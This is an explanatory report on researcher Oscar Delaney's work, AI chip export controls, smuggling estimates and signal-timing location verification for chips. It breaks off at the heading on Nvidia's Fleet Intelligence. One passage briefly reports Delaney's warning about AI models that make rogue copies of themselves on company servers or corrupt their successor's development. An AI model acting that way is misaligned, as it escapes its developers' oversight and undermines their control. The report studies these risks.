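# Oscar Delaney on AI chip security, location verification and chip smuggling

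## Oscar Delaney and what he has written on AI chips

Oscar Delaney is an AI policy researcher who studied what advanced AI means for national security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. Most of his work there concerns the theft of AI models and the rivalry between the United States and China. In it, he discusses AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, mainly as one source of the American lead. He has written little about chips, and his colleagues wrote the institute's main studies of how chips reach China illegally and how the US government could check where they are.

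Delaney studied maths, genetics and philosophy at the University of Queensland. According to his IAPS biography, he then interned as a policy adviser in the Australian government, as a quantitative trader in Hong Kong, and in the UK on policy for screening DNA synthesis orders. Such screening is meant to stop people from ordering the genetic material of dangerous pathogens. He joined IAPS as a research assistant and was an associate researcher by the end of 2025. He has since moved to Macroscopic, a nonprofit that funds AI safety work, where he does grantmaking and research.

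### Chips and the controls on them

Nvidia's H100 is the usual example of an AI chip. Many writers call such chips GPUs (graphics processing units), and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* uses the two terms interchangeably. The largest clusters hold hundreds of thousands of these chips. Erich Grunewald, a senior researcher at IAPS, compares computing power, or "compute", to oil and steel capacity in earlier times because it is scarce, controlled by a few producers, and in demand for both economic and military uses. A government can also withhold chips more easily than ideas.

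Export controls do this by requiring a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the controls. In October 2022 BIS imposed them on the most capable AI chips bound for China, on chipmaking equipment, and on the components China would need to build its own equipment. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* quotes an analyst named Allen, who says China would be "starting from scratch" on those components. BIS closed loopholes in October 2023 and widened the restrictions again in December 2024.

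In its last days, the Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. The framework sorted countries into tiers and capped chip purchases outside the top tier, to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. In *Silent Saboteurs*, analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group thought the caps defied market logic in some cases and might soon be obsolete. By May 2025 the Trump administration was working on a replacement. *Research and News* lists the advice IAPS gave BIS on the replacement, including strict import limits for countries that fail to uphold the American controls.

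Policy then moved towards selling chips. Phenomenal World (2025) described the administration's new priority as exporting the American "AI technology stack", including chips, around the world. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would permit sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to China in exchange for a 25% fee. BIS issued the licensing policy on 13 January 2026. Cassia King, another senior researcher at IAPS, objected that the policy's verification requirements are unenforceable because nobody can feasibly control who uses a chip, or for what, once it is inside China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) bases its case for loosening controls on the claim that AI progress has reached a plateau, so that strict controls would cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little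 benefit. AI progress since February counts against the claim of a plateau.

Congress has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a batch of export control bills, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, was also moving through Congress at the time.

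The controls apply at the point of sale, so smugglers buy chips through a company in a country where the sale is legal, and that company ships them on. The present rules give regulators no reliable way to track where a chip ends up, which is the problem IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* starts from. One response is to build some of the enforcement into the product with hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are features of a chip, its firmware or its supporting software that help to check or enforce rules about the chip's location or use. One such feature might limit how many chips an owner can link together. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers called the general idea "on-chip governance" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which IAPS produced with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

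Location verification, which checks after a sale whether a chip is somewhere the rules allow, is the mechanism that matters most for smuggling. The leading method times a chip's reply to a message from a server at a known location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that an honest buyer could also use such a report to show that its chips have not been diverted, at less cost than other forms of compliance. Location checks do not prevent renting, however. King notes that Chinese developers already rent American computing power on a very large scale from cloud providers outside China, where the chips are allowed to be.

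### Stolen models as a way round the chip controls

In spring 2025 Christopher Covino, who was a senior policy adviser at IAPS, and Delaney published *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet. The article is about model security, but it contains Delaney's most direct statement about chip controls. It begins with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed investors that January, when Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in one day. Covino and Delaney cite experts who put Chinese AI only seven to ten months behind American AI, but say that heavy US investment and the "compounding effects of semiconductor export controls" suggest the United States can keep or widen its lead. They make no other case for the controls and give no figures for their effect.

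Covino and Delaney worry that the lead could also be lost through the theft of AI models. AI companies test and use their strongest models in house before releasing them, and a thief who copied one would have the product of an enormous amount of computing without buying the chips that did it. Running a large model still takes many chips, so theft alone might not help a country that is short of them. But developers can use distillation to train a small model to reproduce the abilities of a large one, as DeepSeek had already done to pass R1's reasoning abilities to smaller models. Covino and Delaney argue that Chinese developers could do the same with a stolen American model, getting round the semiconductor controls and benefiting from billions of dollars of American research.

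They cite military use, cyber operations against US infrastructure, and faster Chinese AI research as motives. The means are easier to document. The security firm CrowdStrike found that China-related hacking activity rose 150% in 2024, and an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. They report that some experts think commercial security products cannot protect any internet-connected system from a determined state.

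Covino and Delaney want intelligence agencies to identify attempted attacks on AI developers and pass on warnings quickly, and other federal agencies to publish security guidance. They also ask the president to designate "AI and Advanced Computing" as a critical infrastructure sector with a federal agency responsible for it. They do not mention smuggled chips, but they do suggest that the new administration work with industry on something similar to earlier proposed export rules, which would have made companies secure the models they store or train overseas.

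This is a persuasive argument for better security at AI companies, but it establishes less about chip policy. It gives a reason to think that chip controls alone cannot protect the American lead, but it doesn't show how much they contribute.

Delaney kept writing about unreleased models for much of 2025. In the middle of the year, Ashwin Acharya and Delaney argued in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that the industry's security was probably too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. They also warned of dangers from the models themselves, such as a system that makes rogue copies of itself on company servers or corrupts the development of its successor. They recommended that the industry learn from the security practices of nuclear and biological research, and that the government look more closely at internal systems. On 28 August he made a similar case for a wider audience in *The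 Hidden AI Frontier*, an article for AI Frontiers. It cites an incident that July in which a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The rest of his IAPS work is less closely related to chips. The institute's research database lists seven items under his name and seventeen under Grunewald's. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which IAPS lists as his, is about the written reasoning that AI models produce before they answer, which overseers can read. Competition may push developers towards designs without it, and the report offers a framework for deciding when developers would need to coordinate to keep it. In another item, Delaney and his colleague Oliver Guest argued that AI companies' safety research leaves important gaps that governments and philanthropists should fill. He also published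 22 posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as OscarD between June 2021 and April 2025, on subjects from GiveWell's discount rates to the Biological Weapons Convention, though none of the titles mentions chips.

### Compute in the deterrence memo

Computing power is more central to *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), a memo he posted to his Substack, *AGI Strategy*, on 9 December 2025. The memo reviews a debate that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang began with their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They forecast that great powers would attack a rival's AI projects, by hacking or even by missile, before letting that rival alone reach artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. This is called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Delaney and Peter Wildeford had already criticised the idea, and *AI Deterrence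 Is Our Best Option*, in AI Frontiers, contains a reply to them.

Delaney splits the forecast into three claims, each conditional on the ones before. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had ASI. He gives about a 60% chance that China would then take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and about a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these come to roughly 25%.

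Chips are relevant to the second claim. China might see no need to attack if it expected to follow close behind, if necessary by stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) late in the race. Delaney's counterpoint is that China's compute disadvantage may keep it from competing "even with the same models as the US". He warns that he does not endorse every reason he lists, so this may not be his settled view. It is in tension with the Cipher Brief piece, in which a stolen model lets China escape the chip controls.

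Both could be partly right. Much depends on how much ability survives distillation into a model that China can run widely, and on how much of a country's advantage comes from running many copies at once. If the number of copies matters most, smuggled chips become more important, because stolen weights don't provide the computing power to run those copies.

By the same reasoning, export controls that keep China from following closely would also give it more reason to sabotage the leader. The H200 announcement, made one day before Delaney posted the memo, was an American move likely to narrow the gap.

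He also comments briefly on other aspects of compute. He says attacks could succeed because computing power is concentrated in places that are relatively easy to sabotage, but a country that adds capacity gradually may never cross a line that clearly provokes an attack. He thinks research on verification is worthwhile whichever side of the MAIM debate one takes, because it would let governments enforce an agreement to pause or limit AI development if they ever wanted one. Without confidence that the other side is complying, each side has a reason to break the agreement first.

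This is the closest he comes to writing about location checks, but inspection under an AI agreement is a bigger job. An export official wants to know whether a particular chip is in China, while an inspector would want to know what a country is doing with chips it may lawfully keep. That requires other mechanisms, such as checks on how a data centre has connected its chips.

### The colleagues who wrote the chip studies

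Asher Brass and Onni Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares methods and proposes a design that, according to IAPS's *Compute Policy*, can work on existing chips. The central work on smuggling is Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a CNAS working paper that IAPS helped to produce. Grunewald then wrote a guide to verification methods that the government could have running within a year. King's *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips* combines measures against smuggling with a ban on remote access to controlled chips, limits on H200 licences, and tighter allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Delaney has little connection to this literature, though he is thanked for feedback in a CNAS report on global compute.

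The case for location verification depends on three questions, the first of which is how many chips are smuggled. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, published by AI Frontiers in May 2025, estimated tens of thousands a year. Whether that is enough to matter depends on how much computing power China can make, buy or rent without smuggling.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate that checking chips' locations would take 100 to 500 new servers, each costing about $25,000 per year. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is small for this industry, so checking locations reliably looks harder than doing it cheaply.

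Whether a legal mandate would be worth its costs to chipmakers and their customers depends partly on what the US government wants. The analyst Winter-Levy argues in Transformer that location checks make sense only while the government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and he doubts that it will care for much longer.

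## How much smuggling there is and how it could be reduced

Delaney and Covino claim that export controls help the United States keep its lead in AI. This depends on the controls keeping most advanced chips out of China. On the most recent estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. The controls may therefore leave China well behind despite the smuggling.

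### Two estimates of the number of chips

Grunewald and Fist estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 AI chips into China during 2024. They worked from press reports and online listings. Six news outlets had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, which together suggested tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. One smuggler had reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged around 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied about 100,000 H100s in all. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and several may be advertising the same chips.

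They fed this evidence into a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and computes a total, to show the spread of possible totals. The model covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies outside China buy small numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on. In the other, cloud companies that serve as fronts buy much larger numbers from server makers or chipmakers and pass on a portion. The results ranged from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, because the number of fronts and the size of their orders are mostly guesses based on a few known cases.

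*Diversion and resale*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in April 2026, gives a larger figure, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

Epoch estimated the total separately from the export side and the Chinese side of the trade. On the export side, its researchers added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Their median guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected. The plausible range is 10% to 80%, enough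 to change the answer eightfold. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. The median was 530,000 for the export side and 700,000 for the Chinese side. Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the export side.

The two headline figures are closer than they look, because Grunewald and Fist counted chips in a single year and Epoch counted computing power over the whole period. Epoch also published a comparison in common units.

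| Estimate | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI, total through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

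The medians for 2024 are close. Most of the extra computing power in Epoch's total comes from 2025, when smugglers moved more chips, many of them Nvidia's newer B200s, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100.

The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch took its ranges for Chinese sellers largely from Grunewald and Fist. Its export-side evidence is more independent, but two cases make up almost 90% of the documented total: the Super Micro prosecution and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips when Nvidia's checks found about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the difference as possibly smuggled, though the missing chips may not be in China. If Megaspeed had an innocent explanation, the documented total would fall by about 40%.

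Even so, it is hard to defend the 2025 claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in CyberScoop, 2026).

### Whether the controls still work

Epoch's figures imply that China had legally imported or produced around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling would have supplied about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the estimate and more than half at the high end. The median estimate of smuggled computing power is about as much as Elon Musk's xAI had at the time. Chinese buyers probably got less use from the smuggled chips than xAI could, because the trade seems to run through dozens of sellers, many filling orders of a few hundred chips.

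In total, China had roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power. This fits Delaney and Covino's claim, but it doesn't prove that the controls caused the shortage. The best evidence that they did is the strong Chinese demand for the chips Nvidia could still sell there. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, before the United States restricted it too in April 2025.

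Critics argue that controls push China to build its own chips and don't stop engineers from using better software to get more from the hardware they have. According to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), the Trump administration accepted the industry's argument that China already has advanced technology and that American companies should compete there. Some China experts answered that China would not need to smuggle on this scale if it had comparable chips.

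China's chip output was certainly small at the end of 2025. Subtracting the H20s from Epoch's 1.2 million leaves Chinese-made chips with at most about 5% of the world's computing power. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of the 22 notable models developed solely in China with known training hardware had used Chinese chips. Selling more American chips might not slow China's own chip industry much. When the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, China responded by restricting imports of the chip.

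The point about software is harder to answer. American developers can apply the same efficiency gains to many more chips, so those gains don't necessarily close the gap between the countries, but they do help China reach any given level of ability sooner. If the worry is that China will reach a particular dangerous capability, rather than which country is ahead, the controls mostly delay it.

Stopping smuggling would also not stop legal sales. The Wire China (2026) noted that the H200 licences reversed years of policy. On the day President Trump announced them, the Justice Department revealed that it had exposed a smuggling ring inside the United States that had sought about 7,000 chips. By the time The Wire China reported on the case, Nvidia could legally sell some of those chips to Chinese customers.

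Epoch's estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which American rules generally permit if the customer and the use pass certain checks. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule meant to limit such renting, which requires licences for advanced American chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Officials decide on those licences case by case, so it's too early to know how much the rule will restrict renting. A crackdown on smuggling would lead some buyers to rent chips legally instead. The United States would still benefit somewhat, because it can cut off access to rented chips but can't recover smuggled ones.

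### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over the diversion of American servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the servers' manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but CNN's Scannell identified it as Super Micro Computer.

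The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, with false documents to satisfy Super Micro's compliance staff. The company then had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent to China. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a specific value on the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China, though they say more generally that "massive quantities" followed the same path. The $2.5 billion is often given as the amount smuggled, but it is the value of everything the company bought in those two years.

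The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse when Super Micro's auditors came to check the servers in August 2025, and later reused some of the replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. The plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China.

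### Delays at the Commerce Department

Officials knew about Megaspeed long before they acted in public. In a joint statement on 17 November, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, and BIS agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. BIS did not move until 23 November 2026 to put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars companies from buying advanced American technology without a licence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

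The two departments say that the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June inspection. However, Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Commerce investigators were months into their work when it suddenly stopped. In December, CBS News reported that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips going to China had almost halted in 2025. According to the extracts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), one former official said that cases "died inside Commerce", and investigators blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others and started taking cases to the FBI.

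The government responds that prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that Commerce has raised export penalties to record levels. The complaint could still be right, because prosecutions could rise while Commerce's own work stalled if investigators were giving their cases to the FBI. The penalties were also mostly for things other than chip smuggling. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties over twelve months, of which $252 million came from a case about chipmaking equipment and $95 million from one about chip design technology.

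Three House committee chairmen asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for a closed briefing. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) also called Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and the Commerce under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler. Huang and Teter gave private interviews on 1 and 2 December. By his own account, which is only one side's, the Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, could not get straight answers from Teter about export compliance.

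### Money, informants, records and inspections

Most proposals for better enforcement begin with the BIS budget. Grunewald and Fist calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, when BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. They urged Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House requested for 2026. The administration has since asked for $450 million for 2027. In the IAPS verification guide, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) doubts that even $450 million would be enough.

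More money would not help with cases that senior officials held back. A bill from Senator Pete Ricketts would have addressed that problem for one company, Megaspeed, by giving Commerce 30 days to decide whether to blacklist it. He proposed the bill the week before the US blacklisted the company (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

Rewarding informants could give BIS evidence it would struggle to find itself. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of April 2025, would set up a reward programme for reports of export violations. Grunewald and Fist recommend copying the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. The SEC has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, implying at least $7 billion in penalties. Smuggling chips in bulk involves warehouse staff,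 shippers and accountants, any of whom might report it. Morgan Lewis' *China-Linked AI Chip Smuggling Network* (2025) discusses a case in which a logistics employee's report allowed the government to place an undercover agent in the warehouse.

Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. This may be more useful than informants' tips if the agency itself is the obstacle, since a tip achieves little when nobody follows it up.

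A registry would give investigators a record of who should have which chips. Grunewald and Fist argue that BIS could create something close to one under its existing powers by requiring companies to report each export, re-export and change of ownership. Investigators could then routinely make the comparison that exposed Megaspeed's missing chips. The records would be reliable only if companies reported honestly or someone checked the reports.

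Avellar divides that checking between BIS, exporters and independent auditors. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no system for doing so exists yet. Before a sale, exporters can search company records for hidden owners and ask whether the order suits the customer's business. These checks might have raised doubts in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors say the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. They cannot reveal what a customer does with the chips after the sale.

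Auditors can inspect a site in person or direct someone through it by video. Video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage. Visits are more reliable, though the replica servers show that an inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers may learn very little. Testing whether the servers work would take more time and skill. Avellar already considers visits too expensive for routine use, and suggests keeping them for risky exports and for cases where a cheaper check, such as timing a chip's signal, finds a problem.

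## How timing a signal can show where a chip is

Timing a chip's reply to a message could help BIS decide which data centres to inspect. Delaney's published work doesn't assess whether this is feasible. When IAPS staff commented on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025, Delaney wrote about transparency at AI companies. Onni Aarne wrote about location verification, which the plan proposed to explore, and noted that he and Asher Brass had published the first full report on the idea in 2024.

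In that report, Brass and Aarne conclude that chipmakers could soon add location checks with new software alone, at fairly low cost. They seem right about the timing itself, which relies on simple physics. It is harder to be sure which chip replied and to know what to do about chips that don't reply.

### From a delay to a distance

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the sender. A check has four steps:

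1. At the factory, the chipmaker stores a secret key in the chip. The key lets the chip sign messages in a way that others can check but can't imitate.
2. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts timing.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops timing, checks the signature, and calculates how far away the chip could be.

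Because the number is new each time, the owner can't record an old reply and play it back from a computer near the landmark. The landmark does all the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's own clock.

If the round trip takes a time t and signals travel at a speed v, then the chip's distance d from the landmark obeys

d ≤ v·t/2

The signal travels at least the distance d each way, so it covers at least 2d in the time t. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

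A few kinds of link, such as lasers between satellites, can be faster than fibre. A stricter version of the test therefore uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The same reply then means the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out Shenzhen, because a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even at that speed.

The owner can slow a reply down by holding it back or sending it on a detour, but nobody can make it travel faster than light. Ordinary networks add delay too. Brass and Aarne describe a message that travels 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. Such delays make a chip look further away than it is, so a chip that replies slowly might be in China, or it might be in Singapore with a bad connection. Average delays between Seoul and Shanghai are about the same as between Seoul and Bratislava,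 which is nine times as far away.

Brass and Aarne tried the calculation on real network measurements, with a landmark in Osaka and a chip in either Tokyo or Shanghai. They used the fibre speed. The last column below shows the result with the vacuum speed instead.

| Landmark and chip | Round trip | Greatest distance, fibre speed | Greatest distance, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore landmark (example above) | 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
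| Osaka landmark, chip in Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Osaka landmark, chip in Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

The Tokyo chip passes at fibre speed, because the limit is too short to reach China, but narrowly fails at vacuum speed, because Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. A landmark in Tokyo would probably solve the problem, but the example shows how much the stricter vacuum-speed test depends on nearby landmarks. Based on their own experiments, Brass and Aarne expect that test to leave uncleared many chips that are where their owners say they are, perhaps more than half.

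### Why it is easier to rule out China than to find a chip

Brass and Aarne distinguish finding a chip that could be anywhere from showing that it isn't in a forbidden country. To find a chip, officials would combine the results from several landmarks. Each result places the chip within a circle on the map, so the chip is somewhere in the area where the circles overlap. Finding it precisely requires landmarks on all sides, possibly including some in unfriendly countries, whose governments could tamper with them.

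The owner can also distort the location estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. In experiments that Brass and Aarne cite, added delays moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In other work, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimate by about 700 km.

A single fast reply to a landmark in a friendly country is enough to show that a chip is outside China. Adding delay only makes it harder for the owner to show this. Brass and Aarne suggest setting a time limit for each landmark and treating any chip that misses it as possibly in a forbidden country. AI Frontiers notes that heavy delay could make a chip's possible range cover the entire globe, which would itself be suspicious.

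*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the same idea to test a cloud provider's claim about where a rented chip is. If the claimed place lies outside the area where the circles overlap, the claim is false. Of the 169 servers that responded in its test, one replied faster than light could have travelled from its registered location, so that location was presumably wrong. A landmark with a wrong address could let a chip in China pass the test, so whoever runs the system has to check the landmarks' locations too.

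Clearing chips also becomes less reliable if the operators replace the physical limit with an estimate. In a later, unsigned plan for implementing the method, IAPS proposes that landmarks measure the delays between one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. The distance limit would then be set so that about 95% of those measurements fall within it. This gives smaller, more useful circles, because signals on real networks travel slower than light. But a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could make a chip look closer to the landmark than it is.

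### Comparison with GPS

GPS can locate a receiver to within about 3 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing over the internet, but a chip's owner can fake the result. The receiver works out its own position from satellite signals and then reports it, so feeding it false signals produces a false report. Researchers have built equipment to do this for about $200. In one demonstration, a University of Texas team steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. GPS signals also don't pass easily through the walls of a data centre.

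Timing avoids this because the landmark makes the measurement. Accuracy to within a few hundred kilometres is often enough for an export official, who needs to know only which country the chip is in. Satellite positioning could still be useful near a border. The IAPS plan suggests adding authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo system, which are harder to fake, but the data centre would have to install an antenna.

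### How many landmarks, and at what cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They think several dozen landmark servers would cover the world, because most of the Americas, Africa and Western Europe is so far from China and Russia that a few servers per continent would be enough. They calculate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so forty servers would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years. They call these calculations extremely tentative.

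The later IAPS estimate reported by Transformer is many times higher, at least $2.5 million a year, though the operators could save money by renting servers, as a demonstration on Nvidia H100s did when it ran its landmarks on Google's cloud. The server costs don't include engineering work at the chipmaker or pay for the people who would follow up suspicious results. Following up could cost much more than the engineering if the system raises many false alarms.

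The number of landmarks needed depends mostly on how close the permitted places are to forbidden ones. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. To show that a chip isn't in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive a reply within 1 millisecond if signals travel at fibre speed, or two thirds of a millisecond at vacuum speed. That limit includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. According to the IAPS plan, Taiwan and South Korea will probably need especially dense coverage. The plan cites research that located computers to within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States with 450. Networks around Taiwan are different, so these results may not hold there, and the plan says that accuracy in the permitted countries needs testing.

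### False alarms and silent chips

Like Brass and Aarne, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a LessWrong post that tried out the method, identified frequent false positives as a potential problem. Much of this looks fixable. Networks can only add delay, so the fastest of many replies is the most informative. Under the IAPS plan, each landmark would send about 20 messages and keep only the shortest time, and results would be compared over hours or days before a chip was treated as suspicious. If a data centre's connection is always slow, neither step helps, and the only fix is a closer landmark.

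Chips that never reply are a harder problem. A smuggler's simplest option is to keep the chips from contacting the landmarks, and an AI chip can still do useful work on a private network inside China. Chips that haven't been smuggled may also fail to reply, because they are in storage or under repair, or because the company's firewall blocks outside messages. Avellar points out that timing reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them.

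A chip's failure to reply is therefore useful evidence only if someone knows that the chip exists and who should have it. With a registry of owners, officials could ask why 5,000 chips in Malaysia had stopped replying and send an inspector. The IAPS plan would require owners to report when they resell chips or take them out of service. The system could then continuously check every buyer for gaps like the one at Megaspeed, though it wouldn't show where the missing chips had gone.

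A working location check would also have made the alleged deception in the Super Micro case harder, because non-working replicas can't sign a message. The defendants would have had to explain why thousands of chips weren't responding.

### Keeping the key inside the chip

The signature identifies the chip only as long as the secret key stays inside it. Anyone who copied the key could have another computer near the landmark send replies that looked genuine while the real chip ran in China. The chip also relies on an ordinary processor in the same server to pass its messages to the internet, and the IAPS plan warns that this processor must not be able to copy the chip's credentials or use them from a distance.

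James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores the key on the chip, where it is tiny and hard to remove. However, Nvidia didn't design this protection to withstand an advanced attacker who has the chip in hand, as a smuggler's customer would. Each chip has its own key, so such an attacker would have to repeat the work on every chip. This probably protects against traders who move a few hundred chips at a time, but less so against a government that is willing to spend heavily and doesn't mind being discovered. Brass and Aarne accept that determined attackers could get round the system, and compare it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

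In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead of a key, since no two chips are made exactly alike. In their test, the many small processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so differs from chip to chip. The landmark sends a random number that changes the race each time, so an owner can't reuse an old result. It then compares the result with records the chipmaker made before selling the chip.

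Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the race 10 times on each chip with each of two random numbers, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of every 10 runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they used the better match of two runs (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

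This result is promising, but the sample was very small. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling apart the hundreds of thousands that Nvidia sells. Tee and Happel also haven't shown that a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, warms up or travels, and they haven't ruled out that an attacker could predict it by simulating the chip.

Speed may be the biggest obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total to find the travel time. An owner who could finish a run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. For now, fingerprints could help an inspector confirm a chip's identity, but they are too slow to replace the key in a timed check.

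### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

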